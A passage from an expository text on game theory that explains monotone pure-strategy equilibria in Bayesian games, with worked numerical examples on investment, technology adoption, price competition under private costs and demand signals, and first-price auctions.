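A game that satisfies all three conditions can also have equilibria that are not monotone in type, but they must lie between the largest and smallest equilibria. Suppose θ is 0.6 for high types and 0.5 for low types, and nothing else changes.

| Types of the other player that invest | Gain of a high type | Gain of a low type |
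|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| High only | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Low only | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Neither | −0.4 | −0.5 |

The strategy in each row is an equilibrium if both players follow it. In the third row, low types invest and high types do not, even though investing is worth more to a high type for any given action by the other player. Each player expects the other to have the same type, so a low type expects the other player to invest and a high type does not.

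Equilibria in between can also respond unexpectedly, with investment falling when θ rises. The earlier game in which θ is 0.4 or −0.1 has a third equilibrium, in which high types invest with probability 6/7. A high type then expects the other player to invest with probability 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 and is indifferent. If θ rises to 0.5 for high types, they are indifferent when high types invest with probability 5/7, so they invest less often in this equilibrium.

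This fall is unlikely to be a good prediction. If high types still invest with probability 6/7 when their θ rises to 0.5, each gains 0.1 from investing and so would invest for certain. Repeated best replies then move play up to the largest equilibrium, not down to the new intermediate one. Vives and Vravosinos report a general version of this point, which is due to Federico Echenique. An equilibrium is unstable if it varies continuously with a parameter but fails to rise with it.

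### When beliefs rise

Van Zandt and Vives also show that if every type's beliefs about the others rise in the sense of first-order dominance, the largest and smallest equilibria rise. If we run the process from above under the old beliefs and then under the new ones, each type's reply in every round is at least as high under the new beliefs, so the process cannot end at a lower point. The same applies to the process from below.

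For example, suppose high types initially assign probability 0.5 to the other player being high, and low types assign 0.3. If we start with everyone investing, low types stop investing first. A high type then gains 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1 from investing, so high types stop too, and nobody invests in the only equilibrium. If the high types' probability rises to 0.7, the game becomes the one in the earlier table, and high types invest in its largest equilibrium. The players' beliefs need not come from a common prior.

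Increasing the correlation between types has a different effect, since it makes high types more optimistic and low types less so. Suppose θ is 1.1 for high types, who therefore always invest, and 0.6 for low types. If types are independent and equally likely to be high or low, a low type gains 0.6 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.1 from investing when only high types invest, so everyone invests in the only equilibrium. If the probability of having the same type rises to 0.7, this gain becomes 0.6 + 0.3 − 1 = −0.1, and only high types invest in the smallest equilibrium.

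### Why first-order dominance is enough

First-order dominance is enough here, although it was too weak for an investor whose payoff had only single crossing differences. Suppose the other players follow monotone strategies. If another player's type is higher, that player's action is at least as high, which does not reduce the gain from a higher action. The higher type may also affect the gain directly, and by the second condition this effect is not negative. The gain is therefore a nondecreasing function of what the player doesn't know, and a first-order improvement in beliefs does not lower the expected value of such a function.

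We can see this in the investment game without calculation. With only two actions, a monotone strategy is to invest if one's type is above some cut-off. The probability that the other player invests is then the probability that their type exceeds the cut-off, and first-order dominance means that this probability does not fall, whatever the cut-off.

Affiliated types satisfy the third condition, but affiliation is stronger than necessary. Suppose a higher signal changes the probabilities a player assigns to the other player's type being low, middle or high from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. This is a first-order improvement but not a likelihood ratio shift, so the signals are not affiliated. The higher signal still does not make the other player less likely to invest, whichever cut-off that player uses.

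Kunimoto and Yamashita (2018) prove a converse in *Order on Types based on Monotone Comparative Statics*. They ask which types must choose higher actions in every supermodular game, rather than starting with an ordering of the types. Being more optimistic about the state does not guarantee a higher action. In the investment game, a player with θ = 0.4 who expects the other to invest with probability 0.7 gains 0.1 from investing. A player with θ = 0.45 who expects the other to invest with probability 0.5 loses 0.05, even though investing is worth more to this player against any given action by the other.

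Their condition therefore applies first-order dominance to beliefs at every level. The higher type must be more optimistic about the state, more optimistic that the others are optimistic about it, and so on. They call this the *common certainty of optimism*. If one type ranks above another in this sense, its actions in the largest and smallest equilibria are at least as high in every supermodular game that meets some technical conditions. If it does not, its action is not at least as high in some supermodular game.

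Kunimoto and Yamashita construct a single game that detects every failure of the condition. The version for one player asks for a number b between 0 and 1 for each of various events of the form "the state is at least this high". The player earns b if the event occurs and pays b²/2 either way. If the player gives the event a probability of p, the expected payoff is

bp − b²/2,

which is highest when b = p. The player's best choice therefore reveals the probability of each event, and all these choices rise exactly when beliefs rise in the sense of first-order dominance. For instance, someone with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three states would choose 0.6 for "at least middling" and 0.3 for "high". If the probabilities changed to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the choices would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the fall from 0.3 to 0.2 would show that the change was not a first-order improvement.

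This game is supermodular because the gain from a larger b is higher when the event occurs, and the event occurs only in higher states. With several players, each also makes choices that reveal their beliefs about the others' beliefs. The game allows combinations of numbers that no probability distribution could produce, because without them the possible choices might not form a lattice when the state has several components.

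### Adopting a new technology

Vives applies the theorem to a large group of people who are each deciding whether to adopt a new technology. Someone with cost c gains

ka − c

from adopting, where a is the share of people who adopt and k is positive. Each person knows only their own cost. The costs are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ, and any two people's costs have a correlation of ρ, which is at least 0 and less than 1.

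If we treat a lower cost as a higher type, this game satisfies all three conditions. Its largest and smallest equilibria are therefore monotone, which means that people adopt exactly when their cost is below some threshold c*. Someone whose cost equals the threshold must be indifferent, so c* must equal k times the share of people whom this person expects to have lower costs. This gives

c* = kΦ(√[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)] × (c* − m)/σ),

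where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The right side rises with c*. If its slope is always below 1, there can be only one solution, and this is so when

k√[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)] < σ√(2π).

The largest and smallest equilibria then coincide, so there is only one equilibrium of any kind. Suppose k = 1, m = 0.5 and σ = 0.25. With a correlation of 0.25, the slope reaches about 1.24, and there are three possible thresholds, at about 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. With a correlation of 0.75, the slope is at most about 0.60 and the only threshold is 0.5.

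A high correlation has this effect because people near the threshold become unsure what the others will do. Someone whose cost equals the threshold expects other people's costs to be close to it, with about half on either side, and so expects about half of the others to adopt, almost regardless of where the threshold is. If the correlation were perfect, everyone would know everyone else's cost, and everyone adopting and no one adopting would both be equilibria at any common cost between 0 and 1. Games of this kind, in which players receive slightly different signals of the same underlying state, are called *global games*.

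Economists usually solve these games by eliminating dominated strategies round by round and showing that only one threshold survives. As Vives points out, the theorem implies that the largest and smallest equilibria have thresholds, so only the equation for c* needs checking. The equation also shows that uniqueness depends on weak complementarities. A small k, widely dispersed costs and a high correlation each make the best threshold less sensitive to the threshold others use. *Existence and Uniqueness Theorem of Continuous and Monotone Bayesian Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gives a similar condition for a broader class of games. It constructs the largest and smallest equilibria by Van Zandt and Vives's method and shows that they coincide if the cross-effects between players are small enough.

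### Buying better signals

In the examples above, the players' information was fixed. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, let players buy a signal about a common unknown state before they act. No player sees how much the others spent. The games otherwise satisfy Van Zandt and Vives's assumptions, and the players' signals are independent given the state.

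To compare signals, Amir and Lazzati use the *supermodular order*. One signal is better than another if it gives a higher average to every supermodular function of the signal and the state, while both signals have the same overall distribution. Suppose the signal and the state are each high or low with equal probability, and they match with probability q. The average of a function h is

(q/2)[h(high, high) + h(low, low)] + ((1 − q)/2)[h(high, low) + h(low, high)].

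If h is supermodular, the first bracket is at least as large as the second, so the average never falls as q rises.

In an equilibrium with monotone strategies, a player's payoff is supermodular in the player's signal and the state. A higher signal leads to a higher action, and a higher action is worth more in a higher state, where the others also tend to choose higher actions. A more informative signal therefore raises the player's expected payoff if the others do not change their strategies. It also makes the player's actions more spread out, because the player relies more on the signal.

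Amir and Lazzati then ask how much players will spend. Suppose each extra unit of spending raises q by at least as much as the one before. For any fixed rule for using the signal, the expected payoff is linear in q, so it is a convex function of spending. The payoff from the best rule is the maximum of these convex functions, so it is convex too, and it stays convex after subtracting the amount spent. A convex function is highest at one end of its range, so each player buys either the best signal available or the worst. Amir and Lazzati acknowledge that assuming increasing returns is restrictive.

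Lehmann's criterion, which ranked sources of information for the investor, does not suit these games. Amir and Lazzati explain that it is ordinal, while the payoffs here involve sums over the other players' signals.

### Players who average incorrectly

Averaging preserves increasing differences for any weights, so the argument also covers players whose weights are wrong. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, study players who know how often the others take each action but overlook what those actions reveal about the state. Economists call such players *cursed*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where bidders overpay because they forget that winning means others thought the object was worth less.

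In one example, the state is good with probability 3/4. Player 1 sees the state and enters only if it is good. Player 2 does not see the state and gains 1 from entering if player 1 enters. If player 1 stays out, player 2 loses 1 by entering in the good state and 5 in the bad one. Because player 1 stays out only in the bad state, entering is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 5 = −½ to player 2. A cursed player 2 thinks player 1's choice is unrelated to the state, and so expects to lose ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 5 = 2 by entering when player 1 stays out. Entering seems worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 2 = ¼, so player 2 enters.

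Cursed players behave as if their payoffs were averages over the state, given their own information. If the original payoffs satisfy the cardinal conditions, so do these averages. Cohen and Li show that in supermodular games, each type therefore has a highest and a lowest action consistent with common knowledge that everyone reasons this way. They also show that the highest actions form an equilibrium among cursed players, and so do the lowest. Assuming an equilibrium therefore doesn't narrow the bounds, which is also true for rational players.

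### What the cardinal conditions leave out

Milgrom and Shannon's ordinal conditions also define a class of games in which best replies are increasing if players know each other's types. Vives sees two practical disadvantages in these conditions. They can't be characterised by derivatives, whereas a smooth payoff has increasing differences exactly when its cross-derivatives are nonnegative. A sum of payoffs may also fail the conditions even if each payoff satisfies them, as the opening example shows, and the expected payoff in a Bayesian game is a sum.

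Even the ordinal conditions exclude the many games in which a higher action by one player makes a higher action less attractive to another. When two firms choose how much to produce, for instance, higher output by one usually lowers the other's best output. With only two players, we can reverse the order of one player's actions, so that a lower output by firm 2 counts as a higher action. Vives and Vravosinos note that the results for supermodular games then apply.

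Now suppose each firm has private information. It knows only its own unit cost, and a lower cost makes a higher output more attractive. If this reversal makes lower outputs count as higher actions for firm 2, its higher costs must also count as higher types. Van Zandt and Vives's third condition then requires that when firm 1's cost falls, firm 1 consider a higher cost for firm 2 more likely. This holds if the costs are independent or move in opposite directions, but not if they tend to fall together. Vives's 1990 approach still gives a pure-strategy equilibrium in that case, because it makes no assumption about beliefs, but the equilibrium may not be monotone in cost.

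Athey's existence theorem requires only that each player's best reply be monotone in type when the others use monotone strategies, so the players' actions need not be complements.

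## Price competition with private information about costs or demand

When one firm raises its price, its rivals often have a reason to raise theirs. Yet many models of price competition lack the increasing differences on which the lattice approach relies. Suppose firm 1 charges p₁, its rival charges p₂, and firm 1 sells p₁^(−e) p₂^k units, with e above 1 and k above 0. If each unit costs c, firm 1's profit is

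(p₁ − c) p₁^(−e) p₂^k,

and a small increase in p₁ changes it at the rate

p₁^(−e−1) [ec − (e − 1)p₁] p₂^k.

The bracket is zero at the monopoly price, ec/(e − 1), and negative above it. Raising p₁ above the monopoly price therefore lowers profit, and lowers it more when p₂ is higher, because firm 1 then has more customers. For example, with e = 2, k = 1, c = 1 and demand multiplied by 16 to avoid fractions, the monopoly price is 2. Raising p₁ from 2 to 4 lowers profit from 4 to 3 if the rival charges 1, and from 8 to 6 if the rival charges 2.

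The logarithm of profit is ln(p₁ − c) − e ln p₁ + k ln p₂, which has no term containing both prices. Profit is therefore log-supermodular but not supermodular. With other demand functions, profit is log-supermodular in the two prices if a higher p₂ never makes firm 1's demand more sensitive, in proportional terms, to p₁. Logit demand and some linear demand functions have this property.

If the firms know each other's costs, we can replace profit by its logarithm and use the lattice approach. As Vives notes, the replacement does not change best replies. But a firm that does not know its rival's cost maximises expected profit, and maximising the expected logarithm of profit can lead to a different price.

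### A higher rival price can lower the best reply

Suppose firm 1 has a unit cost of 1 and can charge 2 or 3.

| Firm 1's profit | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges 2 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Firm 1 charges 3 | 1 | 5 | 12 |

The ratio of the second row to the first rises from 0.5 to 0.625 to 1.2, so profit is log-supermodular. The rival's cost is equally likely to be low or high. If the rival charges 1 when its cost is low and 3 when it is high, firm 1 earns 6 on average by charging 2 and 6.5 by charging 3. If the low-cost rival raises its price from 1 to 2, these averages become 9 and 8.5, so firm 1 lowers its price from 3 to 2.

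The rival's increase gives firm 1 many more customers in the state where it would rather charge 2, so that state gets more weight in the average. Best replies can therefore fall when a rival's strategy rises, so Tarski's theorem does not apply.

### The single crossing condition for games

In *Single Crossing Properties and the Existence of Pure Strategy Equilibria in Games*, Athey (2001) holds the opponents' strategies fixed and asks how a player's best reply changes with the player's type. A game satisfies the *single crossing condition* if each player's interim payoff has single crossing differences in that player's action and type whenever all the opponents use monotone strategies. Each player then has a monotone best reply to monotone strategies. The condition does not require a best reply to rise when an opponent's strategy rises.

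To check this in the example, suppose the rival charges 2 if its cost is low and 3 if it is high. Firm 1's cost is now 1 or 1.2, and the firm considers a low-cost rival less likely when its own cost is 1.2.

| | Cost of 1 | Cost of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the rival's cost is low | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Expected sales at a price of 2 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| Expected sales at a price of 3 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
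| Expected profit at a price of 2 | 8.6 | 7.52 |
| Expected profit at a price of 3 | 7.1 | 8.91 |

The firm charges 2 when its cost is low and 3 when it is high, for two reasons. A higher cost raises the ratio of the two profit margins from 2 to 2.25. It also makes a high rival price more likely, which raises the ratio of expected sales from 0.41 to 0.53.

Both effects hold more generally under log-supermodularity. The margin p₁ − c₁ is log-supermodular in price and cost. If demand is log-supermodular in all prices and each rival's price is nondecreasing in its own cost, demand is also log-supermodular in p₁ and the rivals' costs. Averaging over the rivals' costs preserves this property if costs are affiliated. Athey (Theorem 4) proves more generally that a game satisfies the single crossing condition if payoffs are nonnegative and log-supermodular in all actions and types, and the types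 are affiliated. In a pricing game, nonnegative payoffs mean that no firm sells below cost.

Athey's 2002 paper contains both the theorem on log-supermodular payoffs and a converse (Proposition 1). Best replies to monotone strategies are monotone for all nonnegative log-supermodular payoffs if and only if types are affiliated. An economist who knows only that profits are log-supermodular must therefore assume affiliated costs to be sure that firms with higher costs charge more. Costs may be affiliated, for example, because the firms buy the same materials.

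A weaker condition on beliefs can again suffice when we know more about the payoffs. If the two firms sell substitutes, firm 1 earns at least as much when its rival charges more. So if the rival's price rises with its cost, firm 1's payoff never falls as the rival's cost rises, just as the earlier firm's payoff never fell as the state rose. It is then enough for the probability that the rival's cost exceeds a given level to be log-supermodular in that level and firm 1's own cost.

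### From monotone best replies to an equilibrium

Athey first assumes that each player has finitely many actions and that types are single numbers with a continuous distribution. A monotone strategy is then a step function, which we can describe by its *jump points*, the types at which the player moves to the next action. With three possible prices, jump points of 0.5 and 1.2 mean that the firm charges the lowest price if its cost is below 0.5, the middle price if it is between 0.5 and 1.2, and the highest price if it is above 1.2. If both jump points are 0.8, the firm never charges the middle price. The jump points don't specify what a firm charges when its cost equals one of them, but this doesn't affect the other firms because each single cost has probability zero.

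Suppose two firms can each charge 2 or 3, and their costs are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 2. Sales are as follows.

| Firm's sales | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm charges 2 | 13 | 21 |
| Firm charges 3 | 4 | 8 |

For a firm with no costs, charging 3 instead of 2 lowers profit by 14 if the rival charges 2 and by 18 if the rival charges 3, so profit does not have increasing differences. But profit is log-supermodular, because the ratio of the firm's sales at 3 to its sales at 2 rises from 0.31 to 0.38 when the rival raises its price from 2 to 3. If the rival's jump point is 1.5, the rival charges 3 with probability 1/4. A firm with cost c then expects to earn 15(2 − c) by charging 2 and 5(3 − c) by charging 3. These profits are equal at c = 1.5, so it is an equilibrium for both firms to use this jump point.

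To prove that an equilibrium exists in general, Athey uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem. Consider a rule that assigns a set of best replies to every combination of the players' strategies. The theorem guarantees a combination that belongs to its own set of best replies if three conditions hold:

1. The strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set.
2. Each set of best replies is nonempty and convex.
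3. Limits of best replies are best replies to the limiting strategies.

Jump points satisfy the first condition because the average of two increasing lists of numbers is also increasing. The third condition requires expected payoffs to vary continuously with the jump points, which they do because moving a jump point slightly changes the actions of only a small fraction of types. Continuity would fail if a tenth of all rivals had a cost of exactly 1.5, because moving their jump point past 1.5 would change the firm's payoff abruptly.

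The main step is to show that the sets of best replies are convex. This is easy with two actions. If jump points of 1 and 1.4 are both optimal, for example, every type between 1 and 1.4 is indifferent between the two actions, so any jump point in that range is also optimal.

With more actions, take two optimal strategies and average their jump points. Suppose the average strategy assigns action a to an interval of types that includes t. At least one of the original strategies, say the first, must also assign a to an interval of types. If t is in the first strategy's interval, a is optimal for t. If t is below that interval, the first strategy hasn't yet jumped to a at t, so the second must already have reached a or a higher action, and that action is optimal for t. Since a is optimal for some higher type and sets of best actions rise in the strong set order, the smaller of the two actions,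 a, is also optimal for t. If t is above the interval, the same argument works with the directions reversed.

This argument relies on the strong set order, which the single crossing condition supplies. Without the condition, a pure-strategy equilibrium may not exist, as a game due to Radner and Rosenthal shows. Each of two players chooses one of two actions. Player 1 receives a dollar from player 2 if their actions match, and nothing otherwise. Their types are uniformly distributed over all pairs between 0 and 1 in which player 1's type is at most player 2's. The types don't affect payoffs, but each player's type gives information about the other's. Player 2's best reply to a monotone strategy is nonincreasing, because player 2 wants to avoid a match. As Athey explains, player 1 essentially copies any pure strategy of player 2, while player 2 wants to reverse any pure strategy of player 1,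 so no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium.

### A continuum of prices

To let firms choose any price in an interval, Athey takes equilibria of games with finer and finer price grids. By Helly's selection theorem, any sequence of monotone functions with common bounds has a subsequence that converges to a monotone function. Without monotonicity, strategies might have no convergent subsequence because they could, for example, switch between two prices over ever smaller intervals of costs.

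The limiting strategies are an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous in the actions. At every stage, each type's price is at least as profitable as any other price on the grid. Any alternative price is the limit of a sequence of grid prices, so taking limits in this comparison shows that the type's limiting price is at least as profitable as the alternative.

Payoffs are not continuous if the firms sell identical products, because a firm that slightly undercuts its rivals takes the whole market. If costs are independent, the expected profit of a firm with cost c is

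(p − c) × demand at p × probability that p is the lowest price,

ignoring ties. Only the first factor contains c, so expected profit is log-supermodular in price and cost whatever strategies the rivals use. Finding an equilibrium on each grid is therefore no harder than before, but in the limit two firms might charge the same price with positive probability. Athey rules this out by showing that, once the grid is fine enough, one of them would gain by undercutting the other slightly. The result also covers affiliated private costs, and the firms do not have to be alike.

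### What the two approaches require and deliver

The lattice approach requires increasing differences in the players' actions, but Vives's version makes no assumption about beliefs. Athey's approach allows best replies to fall when rivals' strategies rise, but it needs an assumption such as affiliation to make best replies monotone in type. It also requires one-dimensional actions and types and type distributions without atoms, whereas Van Zandt and Vives allow multidimensional actions and types and discrete type distributions.

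Athey's theorem guarantees at least one monotone equilibrium, but it need not be the largest or smallest equilibrium, and a largest or smallest may not exist. The theorem also doesn't establish whether equilibrium prices rise when the firms' beliefs do. Repeated best replies need not converge, and they did not appear to in Athey's numerical trials. Moving only part of the way to the best reply at each step did converge in some cases.

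Both approaches apply if payoffs satisfy the cardinal conditions and types are affiliated. Even then, a firm with a higher cost need not charge more in every pure equilibrium, because a firm that is indifferent between prices over a range of costs may choose a lower price as its cost rises. Athey's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which a firm's price never falls as its cost rises.

*On the Existence of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibria in Bayesian Games* (Reny 2011) extends the theorem to more general actions and types. The proof replaces convexity with the weaker requirement that each set of best replies be *contractible*, meaning it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. Extending the approach to games with several periods is harder. Vives and Vravosinos report a result by Jeffrey Mensch that, with three or more periods, best replies may not be monotone even if payoffs are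 supermodular and types are independent.

### Risk-averse firms

Now suppose firm 1 knows its cost but receives a private signal about demand. Strong demand doubles its sales at every price. The rival's price is equally likely to be low or high, whatever the signal.

| Firm 1's profit | Rival's price is low | Rival's price is high |
|---|---|---|
| Weak demand, lower price | 2 | 3 |
| Weak demand, higher price | 1 | 6 |
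| Strong demand, lower price | 4 | 6 |
| Strong demand, higher price | 2 | 12 |

Profit is log-supermodular, and a firm that maximises expected profit charges the higher price after either signal. Suppose instead that the firm's utility from a profit of z is 1 − 0.8^z. With weak demand, its expected utility is 0.424 at the lower price and 0.469 at the higher one. With strong demand, the figures are 0.664 and 0.646. The firm therefore charges less when demand is strong.

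This utility function has constant absolute risk aversion, so it satisfies the assumption that ruled out a fall in output when a firm's costs fell. But a strong signal doubles the size of the gamble, so the relevant measure is now relative risk aversion, which rises with profit.

The argument from log-supermodularity no longer works here because log-supermodularity is a cardinal property. Doubling all profits keeps their ratios the same but changes the ratios of their utilities. When the rival's price is high, the utility of the higher price is 1.51 times that of the lower price with weak demand, but only 1.26 times with strong demand. For other utility functions, such as −1/z, utility is negative, so log-supermodularity doesn't apply.

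Utility in each state still has single crossing differences, so we can check signed-ratio monotonicity instead. The example violates this condition because the ratio of the utility loss when the rival's price is low to the utility gain when it is high rises from 0.64 to 1.19.

### Several rivals

If firm 1 has several rivals, each state is a list of their signals. The condition for all pairs of states would then have to hold, for example, between a state in which only rival 2's price is high and one in which only rival 3's price is high. The following payoffs show why this requirement can be too strong.

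| Firm 1's gain from a higher price | Both rivals' prices low | Only rival 3's price high | Only rival 2's price high | Both rivals' prices high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low signal | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| High signal | −1 | −4 | 1 | 4 |

The higher price is more profitable only if rival 2's price is high. When rival 3's price is high, a high signal quadruples both gains and losses. In the two middle columns, the ratio of loss to gain rises from 1 to 4, so the condition for all pairs fails. But if the rivals' prices are independent, with probability 0.6 that rival 2's is high and 0.5 that rival 3's is high, the average gain still rises from 0.2 to 0.5.

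Quah and Strulovici's Theorem 2, which also shows that log-supermodularity survives averaging, covers such cases. If the signals are independent or affiliated, the average gain from a higher price is a single-crossing function of firm 1's signal under two conditions. First, the gain must be a single-crossing function of all the firms' signals together. Second, signed-ratio monotonicity must hold for ordered profiles of the rivals' signals when firm 1's signal is the parameter, and for ordered profiles of the other rivals' signals when one rival's signal is the parameter. It need not hold for unordered profiles.

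In the example, we can pair the states in which rival 3's price is low, and separately those in which it is high, so we never compare the two middle columns. Each pair is ordered, and the ratio of loss to gain within it stays at 1. Because of independence, the odds are the same in both pairs. The proof regroups the terms similarly, so it combines only ordered states.

Some restriction on the dependence between rivals is necessary here. If exactly one rival's price is high, and it is rival 2's with probability 0.6, the average gain falls from 0.2 to −1. Signals that make the rivals' prices move in opposite directions like this are not affiliated.

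### Relative risk aversion and demand elasticities

Quah and Strulovici apply Theorem 2 to a firm, firm 1, that knows its constant unit cost and has a private signal about its demand (Proposition 3). They assume that the signals are affiliated and that the rivals use monotone strategies. Let ε₁, which is usually negative, be the elasticity of firm 1's demand with respect to its own price, and let εᵢ be the elasticity with respect to rival i's price. Firm 1's demand and ε₁ both rise with its signal and with its rivals' prices. The rise in ε₁ means that customers become less sensitive to firm 1's price.

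Under these assumptions, firm 1's best price never falls as its signal rises if any one of the following holds, where R is the firm's relative risk aversion:

1. R is always 1, so utility is the logarithm of profit.
2. R is at most 1 and never rises with profit, and each εᵢ never falls when firm 1's signal or another rival's price rises.
3. R is at least 1 and never rises with profit, and each εᵢ never rises when firm 1's signal or another rival's price rises.

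A firm that maximises expected profit has R equal to zero, so it belongs to the second case. The elasticity conditions in that case amount to assuming that demand is log-supermodular.

The value 1 matters because the absolute risk aversion of utility, written as a function of log profit, is R − 1. A proportional increase in profit is a lump-sum increase in log profit, so the proof for a firm whose costs fall applies again, with log profit in place of profit and decreasing relative risk aversion in place of decreasing absolute risk aversion. As before, the parameter may add more in higher states if the new function is convex (R at most 1) and more in lower states if it is concave (R at least 1).

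The weak-demand profits from the last example show how the cases differ. The next table gives the break-even odds that the rival's price is high rather than low. The firm charges the higher price when the odds are above this level. In the second row, a better signal raises profits by half only if the rival's price is high, and in the third only if the rival's price is low.

| Break-even odds | Utility z (R = 0) | Utility ln z (R = 1) | Utility −1/z (R = 2) |
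|---|---|---|---|
| Initial profits | 0.33 | 1 | 3 |
| Profits up by half if the rival's price is high | 0.22 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Profits up by half if the rival's price is low | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, demand responds more to the rival's price. This encourages the firm with R = 0 to charge more, since it has more to gain when the rival's price is high. The firm with R = 2 is already well off in that state, and the extra profit reduces its marginal utility so much that its utility gain from the higher price shrinks. In the third row, the effects reverse. With logarithmic utility, the odds stay the same because only the ratio of the two profits in each state matters.

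If a signal multiplies demand by the same factor at every rival price, as in the example with doubled sales, R can be above or below 1 as long as it never rises with profit. With several rivals, the conditions on how their prices interact still matter.

Private information about costs does not fit this result as easily, because a higher cost lowers profit. If R decreases with profit, a firm with a higher cost is more risk-averse, which discourages it from charging more because a higher price is riskier. With constant relative risk aversion, this effect disappears.

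### Types that are nearly independent

Mason and Valentinyi (2007), in *The Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Pure Strategy Equilibrium in Bayesian Games*, assume limits on how much players affect and know about each other, rather than complementarity or affiliation. They bound how the interim gain from a higher action, per unit of the difference between the actions, changes with types and strategies. The gain must rise with the player's own type at a rate of at least φ₁, whatever the others do. A change in the others' strategies must alter it by at most φ₂ times the distance between the old and new ones. With two actions, this distance is the largest change in any player's jump point, the type at which the player switches actions.

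Suppose there are two players with two actions each, and player 2's jump point moves by 0.1. Player 1's gain at any type changes by at most 0.1φ₂. Since the gain rises with player 1's type at a rate of at least φ₁, player 1's jump point moves by at most 0.1φ₂/φ₁. If φ₂ is below φ₁, every round of best replies brings different strategies closer together. The game then has only one equilibrium, which is monotone, and repeated best replies converge to it from any starting point.

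For payoffs that vary continuously with actions, Mason and Valentinyi show that the following inequality is sufficient:

δ > ιω + νκ.

Three of these numbers, δ, ω and κ, concern the payoff in a known state, again per unit of the difference between actions:

- δ is the lowest rate at which the gain from a higher action rises with the player's own type.
- ω is the largest size of that gain.
- κ is the most that the others' actions can change it.

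The other two concern beliefs. The number ν is the highest value of the density of any one opponent's type. The number ι bounds the standard deviation of the proportional change in the density per unit of the player's own type, so it limits how fast beliefs change with that type.

In the game with prices of 2 and 3 and costs between 0 and 2, a higher cost raises the gain from charging 3 instead of 2 at a rate equal to the sales lost, which is 9 or 13, so δ = 9. The rival's price changes the gain by at most 4, so κ = 4. Since the costs are independent and uniform, ι = 0 and ν = 0.5. The left side of the inequality is 9 and the right side is 2, so the inequality holds and the equilibrium with jump points of 1.5 is the only one.

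The method also allows some correlation, positive or negative. Suppose that the density of the rival's cost c₂, given the firm's own cost c₁, is

½[1 + r(c₁ − 1)(c₂ − 1)].

When r is ½ or −½, the correlation between the costs is 1/6 or −1/6. The density then reaches 0.75, ι is about 0.31 and ω is 18, so the right side of the inequality is about 8.7, still below 9. When r is negative, the costs are not affiliated, but each firm's best price still rises with its cost because the direct effect of cost outweighs the effect of the change in beliefs.

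Mason and Valentinyi also apply the method to firms that choose quantities, where higher output by one firm usually makes higher output less attractive to the others. With three or more such firms, reversing the order of one firm's actions no longer produces a supermodular game.

The equilibrium is unique here when types are nearly independent, whereas in the technology adoption game it was unique when costs were highly correlated. In both games the other players' strategies have little effect on a player's best reply, but here that is because the player's own type matters so much.

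The inequality cannot hold if the firms sell identical products and can charge any price, because a tiny price cut can then change sales by a large amount. Auctions have the same discontinuity, and for them Mason and Valentinyi prove uniqueness only among strategies whose slopes lie between two fixed positive bounds.

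## First-price auctions with three or more unlike bidders

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits a sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the object and pays that bid. We might expect a bidder with a more favourable signal to bid more, but this is harder to prove if the object's value to one bidder also depends on what the others know. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) gives the example of a painting that may be resold or may not be authentic, so each buyer's opinion of it is useful to the others. A winner can also pay more than the object turns out to be worth, so payoffs can be negative and the argument from log-supermodular profits doesn't apply.

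### Two bidders

Suppose two oil companies bid for drilling rights to a tract of land. Company 2 bids 1 after a low signal, 3 after a medium one and 5 after a high one. Company 1 chooses between bids of 2 and 4. To keep the example simple, company 1's own signal affects only its beliefs.

| Company 2's signal | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the tract | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Company 1's profit from bidding 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
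| Company 1's profit from bidding 4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Gain from the higher bid | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability if company 1's signal is low | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Probability if company 1's signal is high | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Company 1's average gain from bidding 4 instead of 2 is −0.4 after a low signal and 0.2 after a high one, so it bids more after a high signal.

Affiliation is enough to guarantee this. Both bids lose when company 2's signal is high, so only the other two states matter. The gain goes from negative to positive as company 2's signal goes from low to middling, and a higher signal for company 1 makes the middling state more likely relative to the low one. First-order dominance would not be enough, as in the investor's problem, because the gain falls from 2 to 0 when company 2's signal goes from middling to high.

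The same argument works for any two bids b < b̄ against one rival. If both bids win, the higher one costs an extra b̄ − b. If only the higher one wins, it earns w − b̄, where w is the value of the object. Since w never falls as the rival's signal rises, the gain from bidding b̄ instead of b changes sign at most once, from negative to positive. If the bidder's own signal also raises w, it can only increase this gain.

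### Symmetric bidders

With several rivals, a winning bid has to beat all of them. If the bidders are alike and the rivals all use the same increasing bidding rule, the rival with the highest signal bids the most, so that signal, y, can replace company 2's signal. Milgrom and Weber show that if all the signals are affiliated, a bidder's own signal x is affiliated with y. They also show that the object's expected value given both signals, v(x, y), never falls when either rises. The argument for two bidders therefore applies to any number of symmetric bidders.

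Milgrom and Weber also derive the equilibrium bidding rule b(x). Let F(y | x) be the probability that the highest rival signal is at most y, and let f be its density. A bidder who bids as if their signal were slightly higher than x pays more whenever they win, and also wins in a few more cases. At the best bid, the cost and the benefit balance:

b′(x)F(x | x) = [v(x, x) − b(x)] f(x | x).

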